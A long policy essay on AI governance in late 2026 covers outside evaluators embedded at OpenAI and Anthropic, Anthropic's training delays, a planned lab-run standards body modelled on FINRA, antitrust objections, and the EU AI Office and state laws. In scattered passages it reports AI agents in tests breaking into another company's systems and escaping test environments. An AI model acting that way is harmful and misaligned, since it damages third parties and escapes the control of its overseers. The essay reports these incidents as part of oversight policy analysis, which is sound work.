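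Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organizations. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until it fired him and two other safety employees, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

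Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing good evaluators, but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's words. On December 3 he wrote that neither lab had fully delivered what was promised. Anthropic, for example, does not give METR access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of its models. Its arrangement with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, covers only a narrow investigation, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

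Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that METR has few staff and close social ties to people at the labs, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. The terms, which came out a month later, answer part of this complaint by giving METR the right to publish without approval. But there are only six evaluators at a company of 5,300 employees, and no law yet stops Anthropic from removing them.

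Even so, the labs have started embedded evaluation, whose rules are still unsettled. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Embedded evaluation therefore seems to be in its formative window, even though the companies hosting it may be well past theirs. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so the first arrangements for evaluators' independence could matter for a long time.

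### A delay without an incident

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced further limits. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and the wait could grow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

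If Anthropic produced a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most about 15 percent, and researchers could do other work in the meantime. The six-week delay is more noticeable, but the company can easily tolerate it.

The delay still goes further than the company's prospectus, if thezvi was right to read the prospectus as a plan to slow down only when rivals did. The delay also suggests that going public doesn't immediately stop founders from putting caution ahead of speed, at least while they hold most of the votes and the company is in a strong position.

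In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He described Anthropic's own measures as first steps that it hopes to formalize over time. Until it does, its founders can easily withdraw them.

### Sorting the causes

Most of these changes had more than one cause. The ranking below is a judgment based on the timing and on what each company said, and the companies have reasons to emphasize some causes over others.

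| Change in 2026 | Likely causes, strongest first | Form | State in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competition, founders' choice | Written policy | In force, with four later versions |
| Summer pauses in training | Incidents | Company decisions | Ended within weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed tests after earlier incidents | Company decision | October release shelved |
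| Evaluators at Anthropic | Founders' choice, incidents, staff pressure | Agreed terms of access | METR at work since October |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Competition, incidents, political pressure | Signed agreements | Four limited pilots |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Founders' choice | Voluntary measure | Just announced |

Competition pushed labs towards both looser and stricter rules. It helped end Anthropic's promise to pause, but it also gave Altman a reason to match Amodei's offer within hours. Amodei calls this second effect a "race to the top". When a recruit says she joined Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

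If he is right, persuading Anthropic to change a practice could also affect what other labs do. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice because they hope it will get them hired. A copied commitment can also be weaker than the original. OpenAI matched the wording of the evaluator pledge in a day but delivered less two months later.

Law seems to have been mostly a secondary factor. ITPro concludes that politics forced OpenAI to work with evaluators, but OpenAI wrote only that the program also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. California sued OpenAI the same week, citing 80 incidents that allegedly showed a loss of control. The suit came too late to explain the agreements, because OpenAI must have negotiated with its evaluators before then, and Transluce had announced its pilot on November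 13. Fear of a lawsuit may still have contributed.

Staff seem to have more influence when a leader is already inclined to agree with them. Anthropic's chief executive was willing to argue for employees' cause in public. The three safety employees who lost their jobs at OpenAI could criticize the company only from outside.

### Plasticity, or reaction to events

The labs changed written policies, training schedules and release plans within months, and twice within days. An optimist could take this record as proof that they are still open to change, and someone who works on lab policy could reasonably expect many more chances to influence them.

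A skeptic would say that the labs react to accidents and rivals, and would have done much the same without outsiders' proposals. Outsiders asked for a pause in 2023 and didn't get one. They praised Anthropic's promise to pause for years, but the company still withdrew it. Training stopped only after agents had broken into someone else's systems.

Frequent rule changes don't show that outsiders can shape a lab, because the lab may be making them for its own reasons. Even a lab that changes its rules every month may be inert, in Hannan and Freeman's sense, if the technology changes faster than its policy. Amodei came close to saying this about the whole industry in September, complaining that safety work was falling behind.

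But the skeptic's account leaves out that the changes built on existing practices. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Months before the breach, participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also drew on a recent exercise in which testers had worked inside a company. The February version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the promise to pause, already had rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

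When the breach made the labs want to show that somebody was checking their work, they could expand an existing practice, and there were people who knew how to do it. The breach probably explains why the pledges came in September, but not why the labs pledged embedded evaluators instead of, say, larger internal safety teams.

Preparation of this kind can be worth a lot even if incidents trigger every change. In years of a rule in force, the expected gain from having a proposal ready is roughly

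chance of an incident × (chance of adoption with the proposal − chance without it) × years the rule lasts

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a serious incident next year. After an incident, a lab would have a 40 percent chance of adopting a rule if outsiders had worked it out in advance, and a 10 percent chance if they hadn't. The rule would last three years. The outsiders' work would then add an expected 0.5 × 0.3 × 3 = 0.45 years of the rule being in force, close to the 0.5 years that the engineer could expect from a year's work at an established lab. If the lab had a 40 percent chance of adopting the rule either way, the gain would be zero. Even after seeing the same incident and the same new rule, the optimist and the skeptic would still disagree about how likely the lab was to adopt it without the outsiders' work.

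Estimating that figure requires cases where the incident was the same but the outside work differed. The July breach is a rough example, since every frontier lab learned of it at about the same time. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk expressed support for Amodei's essay. If labs with long-standing ties to evaluators give them access while equally alarmed labs without such ties don't, the ties probably matter. The comparison would be imperfect, because a lab that built those ties early may simply care more about safety.

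The terms of agreements between labs and evaluators also offer evidence of whether evaluators had any influence. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. Anthropic's terms came out the next day and gave METR substantial freedom to publish. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows openness about limits but restricts conversations with employees. Evaluators seem to have gotten some but not all of what they wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they had no influence. But METR was already negotiating with Anthropic and may have proposed what it knew it could get. Dated drafts from both sides would show what each side conceded.

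Researchers would also need a record of the proposals that failed. A list of only the proposals that labs adopted after incidents will make outsiders look powerful, just as a sample of surviving firms makes founding models look durable. Somebody could register specific requests before the next incident and later count how many the labs adopted, ignored or weakened.

OpenAI's pilots will give an early sign of whether the changes last. If the teams started when they announced their agreements, Transluce's six weeks will end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. The skeptic would find it hard to explain OpenAI renewing the agreements on broader terms when no new breach is in the news. Letting them lapse once attention has moved on would count against the optimist's view, because the signed agreements would have lasted no longer than a training pause.

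## Standards bodies now being founded

The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated their terms with each lab because nobody has yet written a standard for what evaluators may see or publish. Several organizations now want to write standards for frontier AI. The most ambitious is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up themselves.

### How a standard gains force

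A voluntary standard gains force when other people start to rely on it. The National Electrical Code in the United States comes from a private association that has no power to punish anyone. But many state and local governments copy the code into law, some insurers refuse to cover buildings that don't follow it, and testing laboratories normally won't certify products that don't meet it.

In 1980 the association's members were due to vote on plastic conduit, a cheaper rival to the steel tubing that protects wires. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join and vote no, among them the wife of a sales director. This followed the letter of the association's rules, which let new members join in time to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued one of the steel companies under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt that company.

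International standards take longer. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, experts write a draft, then national standards bodies comment and vote, with one vote per country. To pass the main vote, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. If forty participating countries vote and none abstains, eleven can block a draft that the other twenty-nine support. A revised version has to pass the same vote, so eleven countries can also block changes to an existing clause they like.

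A text is therefore easier to influence while experts are drafting it, and a few people can have a large effect at that stage. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) describes the work of one engineer at SaferAI, a nonprofit. Gealy co-edits the AI risk management standard in the European committee and edits an international document on testing language models. An editor turns the committee's comments into wording but can't overrule the committee.

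A government can later make a standard compulsory. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make its AI standards mandatory for frontier companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Large buyers can have a similar effect by requiring compliance in their contracts. Nguyen argues in *Assuring Intelligence* that the first country with trusted ways of checking AI will set global standards, and he stresses purchasing decisions in the next three years.

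Auditors can't check a requirement as vague as "manage risks appropriately", but they can check whether two people signed off each test result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a project called Appia that will translate international standards into criteria that auditors can check. The people who write these criteria may have more practical influence than those who wrote the standards.

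### From Hassabis's essay to the labs' own plan

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026) proposed an American standards body for the most capable models, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. It is a *self-regulatory organization*, meaning that the industry it regulates also runs it. Its members fund it through fees, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

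The proposed body would choose benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating "before year-end".

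Amodei had already proposed a government agency that could block releases from the first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration.

Hassabis's version suited an administration that disliked licensing. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists approving comments from Altman, Musk and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulation. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor, and that the White House was reviewing it. In mid-August, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen et al., 2026) still described the plan as under review.

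A draft executive order then stalled because it didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Chinese journalist 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both accounts could be true if the order lacked support because of the two men's objections. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

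OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Public reports up to early December don't show that the body has launched.

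The fullest description of the Standards Authority's planned work is 李's summary of The Information's reporting, which relies on unnamed sources. The body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define how labs should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

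The group was also discussing possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached. They included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers, Arati Prabhakar and Sriram Krishnan. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation were possible scientific advisers. METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes could be advising the body that accredits her own organization. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when so few people know how to test frontier models. But the first advisers will probably help choose the next ones, so the founders have good reason to write conflict-of-interest rules before they appoint anyone.

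### What FINRA's founders settled

FINRA also grew out of an industry committee that outlasted a government plan. In 1933, under a New Deal law, American investment bankers drew up a code of fair competition and formed a committee to run it. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1935, but the bankers kept a voluntary committee while they discussed a replacement with the SEC. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of brokers register with the SEC and police their own members. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered the next year.

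Brokers didn't have to join, but the Act gave them a strong reason to. The NASD could forbid its members to offer outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other. A firm that stayed out had to buy securities at the price the public paid, which left it little room for profit. Congress didn't make membership compulsory for most brokers who dealt with the public until 1983, forty-four years after the NASD registered.

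Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn that an AI standards body needs a clear plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. The NASD's history supports his point, since its membership stayed voluntary for decades. It also suggests that a voluntary body can work if nonmembers lose something valuable. The reported plans for the Standards Authority include nothing like the dealer discount, although insurers or cloud providers could create a similar incentive by favoring its members.

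One of the NASD's early rules fits the strict definition of an imprint. In 1943 the NASD surveyed its members and found that they had added 5 percent or less to the price on about seven trades in ten. It told them that larger markups would generally be hard to justify. Eighty years later the 5 percent guideline was still in FINRA's rulebook, although computers had long since made trading far cheaper. It had lasted more than five times as long as the fifteen years given to a committee's rule in the engineer's example.

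Other parts of the founding arrangement changed, mostly under government pressure. In 1971 the NASD opened the Nasdaq stock market, so it owned a market and also policed the dealers there. Stocks then traded in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at a quarter of a dollar or more, which benefited the dealers.

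The SEC investigated, and in 1996 it censured the NASD for failing to police its market. The NASD put its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, brought more outsiders onto its boards and promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

The NASD's industry funding and federal supervision have lasted from the start, while its rules on who had to join and who sat on the board changed a great deal. Congress and the SEC could force those later corrections because the founding law had given the SEC authority over the NASD. If the Standards Authority starts without a supervisor, nobody will have that authority over it. A single case can't prove that self-regulators need a supervisor, but it makes the loss of the White House order look more serious than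 a delay.

Even with a supervisor, FINRA faces complaints that it favors the firms that pay for it. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks the fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found that in FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault. Taxpayer-funded regulators are also accused of leniency, so industry funding probably isn't the whole explanation.

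### The choices that would be hard to undo

The table lists five choices the founders of the Standards Authority have to make. The middle column combines Hassabis's proposal with later reports, and the final plan may differ from both.

| Choice | What is known | What makes it hard to change later |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Three founding labs; rules for others undecided | Newcomers join on terms they didn't write |
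| Voting | Hassabis wanted an independent majority on the board; no voting rules reported since | Those who hold votes would have to agree to give them up |
| Funding | Hassabis expected most of it to come from industry | Staff and computing budgets come to depend on the payers |
| Covered models | The body's own benchmarks would decide | Companies plan products around the line |
| Enforcement | Not set out | Members can resist penalties they didn't accept at the start |

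A founder's right to leave could matter more than the penalties. Suppose three labs each pay $100 million a year. If one resigns over a ruling, the body loses a third of its budget and can no longer claim to cover the leading developers. The other two will be tempted to soften the ruling to prevent that. FINRA, by contrast, has roughly 3,000 member firms, and a broker that leaves generally has to stop dealing with the public.

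Fines would have to be very large to make a difference. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $180 million a day, so a $10 million fine would equal about 80 minutes of its revenue. Losing access to a cloud provider or to insurance would matter much more, but imposing those penalties would require either a law or the cooperation of companies outside the three labs.

Unsettled definitions can delay enforcement for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Hassabis would avoid part of this problem by updating his tests as often as every quarter. The definition would then be easy to change, and the lasting decision would be who gets to change it. If the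 labs control the benchmarks, they also control which rivals have to submit to the tests.

The most detailed design advice is in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Two of them have been the chief AI officer or adviser of a federal agency. They compare labs that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. To limit such conflicts of interest, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for U.S. brokers, gives public representatives more seats on its board than the industry has. But they warn that public members can acquire conflicts too.

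Nguyen and colleagues want to separate three jobs from the start. A group with no industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, the labs would pay for shared testing tools, and research institutions and civil society groups would carry out the evaluations. They don't identify a source of non-industry funding for the first group, but the split makes one easier to find because writing definitions needs far less computing than running tests. The labs' plan apparently puts standards, the accreditation of auditors and perhaps testing in one organization.

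They also want multiyear agreements that tie a lab's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. This would weaken a threat to resign. Some test results will be useful to an enemy, so they recommend deciding who may see such results before any exist, because officials tend to classify more when the limits are vague. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. European and Asian governments may otherwise see little reason to trust an American industry's certificate.

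Nguyen and colleagues' most cautious recommendation is to certify a lab's process for monitoring its models and to state openly that early results are provisional. A benchmark result describes one model on one day, and researchers disagree about how much they can infer from it about real dangers. Without these precautions, the body could end up with its own version of the 5 percent guideline, a number that reflected practice in its first years and that nobody got around to replacing.

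*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, proposes that a regulator set the standards, with developers advising but not setting them alone. The standards could never be lowered, and the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on lowering standards would protect early safety rules from labs that later wanted to weaken them, but it would also protect early mistakes. The expiry date would give Congress a chance to correct those mistakes, at the risk of losing the good rules too.

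### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Rivals can usually agree on how to test a product, but agreeing to release products more slowly is much riskier because it restricts supply, as cartels do.

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier labs could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he said this could look like "moat digging", a business term for creating barriers that keep competitors out.

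The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, made a similar complaint. He wrote that AI needs guardrails but accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many of the safety concerns are sincere. But he said in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Many of those rivals publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

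A 30-day review that applied to everyone would leave that gap roughly as it is. The content of the tests could harm competition more. If a developer had to show that it could withdraw a model after release, OpenAI could pass by switching off its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, because copies would already be on other people's computers. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but it would also remove the labs' cheapest competitors.

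The labs respond to this complaint mostly by limiting their own proposals. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for coordination on safety standards. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, let any developer qualify as a frontier lab and give open-source representatives seats on the board. The exemption answers part of the complaint, because a startup with a weaker model would face no new costs. But 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments, and that their models could come under the standards later. By then the founders may have settled the rules without Meta.

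The NASD faced less antitrust risk because it had a government supervisor. In 1975 the Supreme Court dismissed an antitrust case over restrictions on the sale of mutual fund shares, partly because the SEC had extensive authority over them. The Standards Authority can't count on similar protection if it has no supervisor, and the steel companies' defeat in 1988 shows that a private standards vote can lead to an antitrust verdict. This risk may explain why the reported list of functions doesn't include coordinating a slowdown, although Hassabis had proposed it. The risk also gives the labs a selfish reason to want the government involved again.

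### The older venues

Existing standards organizations could do some of this work. The international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, published its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It covers how an organization manages its AI work, and auditors can certify companies against it. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling risk, but not that a particular model is safe.

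For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They found that the international bodies have strong reputations, sound procedures and members from many countries, but struggle with fast-moving technology and questions of values. They recommend that the older bodies handle well-established issues and work with new partner organizations on the newest issues. This supports founding something like the Standards Authority, though it doesn't follow that the labs should run it.

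Standards from the European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, can carry more legal weight. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for the main standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. EU lawmakers have since postponed the duties that the standards support. Most of the committee's work covers high-risk uses such as recruitment software, so it has limited bearing on frontier models.

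In October 2025 the committee's parent organizations tried to speed up work on the standards so they would be ready by the end of 2026. They assigned small groups of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and let a draft skip its final vote if it had passed an earlier one. The parent organizations are decades old, yet they changed a basic procedure under deadline pressure. The change gave more influence to experts who were already drafting and left newcomers with one fewer chance to object.

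An American committee, INCITS, has started work that is closer to the labs' concerns. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced in June that the committee would develop a framework for the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, and invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part.

| Venue | Who takes part | What its documents can do |
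|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts sent by national standards bodies, which vote by country | Support audits and contracts worldwide |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts sent mainly by European national bodies | Help companies show that they comply with the AI Act |
| INCITS | American companies, officials, academics and civil society | Provide a voluntary framework |
| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier AI companies | Set shared practice among members |
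| Standards Authority (planned) | Three labs at first | Undecided |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with no public members or supervisor. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on safety practices but can't compel anyone to follow it. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another such organization would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to respond to public worry.

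The Frontier Model Forum is taking public comments by email until December 21, 2026, on a draft framework about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anyone can suggest a better definition, but the Forum will review comments "in consultation with our members", so its member companies decide whether to use it.

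## Regulators and government testing institutes

A company can leave a standards body it dislikes, but it can escape a regulator only by giving up the market the regulator covers. Politicians and lobbyists therefore fight over how a new regulator will work, and the terms they settle on can last for decades. Political scientists have studied what both an agency's creators and its opponents get out of this fight.

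### How lawmakers bind an agency

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast start from a problem every legislature has. Lawmakers can't foresee all the decisions an agency will make, and its officials may drift from what the lawmakers intended. Correcting those officials is hard in the United States because a new law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president.

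Suppose the strictness of regulation runs from 0 to 10. The House wants an agency to regulate at 4, the Senate at 5 and the president at 7, and they pass a law that aims for 5. If officials move to 6, both houses want to return to 5, but the president prefers 6 and can veto the correction. Unless two-thirds of each house votes to override the veto, the officials can keep any policy between 4 and 7.

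Lawmakers who expect this try to control the agency in advance through its procedures. They decide who hears about a planned rule, who may comment, who may sue and who has to prove what. McCubbins and colleagues argue that these procedures keep favoring the groups that backed the law, even in decisions nobody has thought of yet.

The burden of proof is probably the most powerful of these choices. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Under a 1976 law on toxic chemicals, most existing chemicals stayed on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency could show that they posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years building a case for banning asbestos, but a court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Congress didn't overhaul the 1976 law until 2016.

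Terry Moe added in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that an agency's opponents also help design it. Its supporters rarely have enough votes on their own, so they have to compromise, and opponents ask for features that will make the agency slow or weak. The supporters also constrain the agency with detailed rules, because their opponents may run it one day.

Workplace safety is one of Moe's cases. In 1970 American unions wanted the Labor Department to research hazards, set rules and judge violations. Business groups wanted these jobs divided, and Congress gave research to an institute in a different department and appeals to an independent commission. The division has outlasted the politicians who negotiated it. Someone reading a draft AI law has reason to ask who wanted each clause, because a dull procedural one may come from people who hope the agency will fail.

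### Why agencies follow shocks

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains when such laws pass. Specialists work on proposals for years, while public concerns and politics change for other reasons. A *policy window* is the short period in which a pressing problem, a ready proposal and a favorable political mood coincide. The American drug safety bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and the bill became law the following year.

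In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm applies Kingdon's idea to AI using more recent examples. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal officials had drafted months before the crash. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew on more than 80 recommendations that a commission had published nine months before a large hack was discovered. Existing surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

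In all three cases the proposals came from people who already had contacts in government, as gabsherm acknowledges, so a good document from an unknown group might have gone unread. All three examples are also shocks that led to a law, and the key definition in the cyber incident law was still unsettled four years later.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of January 24, 2024, according to the OECD, months before the AI Act came into force. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their access to the European market and seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

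The percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, so the maximum fine lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, less than the company now takes in each day. In 2027 the maximum will be more than $1 billion. Losing the European market would cost more than either fine, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger threat.

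The Office first used its powers on August 24, when it sent formal requests for information to model developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. In 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this kind of oversight to fire alarms, which let citizens call for help, and contrasted it with police patrols, which look for trouble. An agency with few staff can monitor more activity with alarms than with patrols.

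But incident reporting works only if someone notices the incident. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She added that it had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

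Published counts of the Office's staff measure different things. The 36 people in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) make up the unit that evaluates frontier models. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people and the whole Office more than 140 (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In May 2024 the Commission was already planning for an Office of that size (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024), more than two years before anyone had to investigate hundreds of agents attacking a company.

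The regulation unit and the advanced models unit together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). A Pour Demain report discussed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, newcomers will make up more than a third of the enforcement staff. Applying for one of those jobs may be among the most direct ways to influence how the Office works.

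The EU AI Office has been slow to recruit, however. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed. The Office has since appointed an adviser, and its duties have grown. Since December 2 it has shared responsibility with national authorities for enforcing a ban on AI systems that produce fake nude images of real people without consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

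Lawfare points out that postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 or later doesn't affect the Office's powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

A harder legal problem is whether those powers cover this year's worst incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. Some experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that although the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, they take effect if a model gets out and affects the European market.

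If the courts accept that reading, the Office will have a say in how labs contain models they never meant to release; otherwise, it will have to wait until a model goes on sale. The Office's first investigation and the first judgment on it could determine how far the law reaches for many years.

### Testing institutes and state laws

The UK's AI Security Institute has no comparable powers. It is part of a government department, tests models that the labs choose to share, and exchanges methods with similar institutes abroad. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) credits it with showing how quickly models are improving at complex cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, its budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that its American counterpart gets, which would make it about $80 million.

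A testing institute without legal powers can still have a lot of influence, because a regulator that has never tested a model has to get its methods from others. But labs can stop cooperating with the institute, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them.

U.S. states have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports or a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and under it large developers must make their safety frameworks public and tell the state about critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

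California's and New York's rules differ in ways that will affect how the labs organize their work. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's emergency services office. New York allows 72 hours and creates an AI office inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. That office will inherit procedures written for finance, much as the American testing center inherited those of a standards agency.

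Illinois's audits can't mean much until someone decides who is qualified to carry them out. New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Illinois might well accept California's list instead of making its own, in which case California officials would decide who is qualified to audit in both states. Congress could also override these state laws with a weaker federal one.

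| Body | Powers over the labs | Staff or budget | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Demand documents and access, restrict models, seek fines | 71 people in the two main enforcement units | Whether the law covers models that escape from tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | None by law | About $80 million a year | Whether labs will ever have to cooperate |
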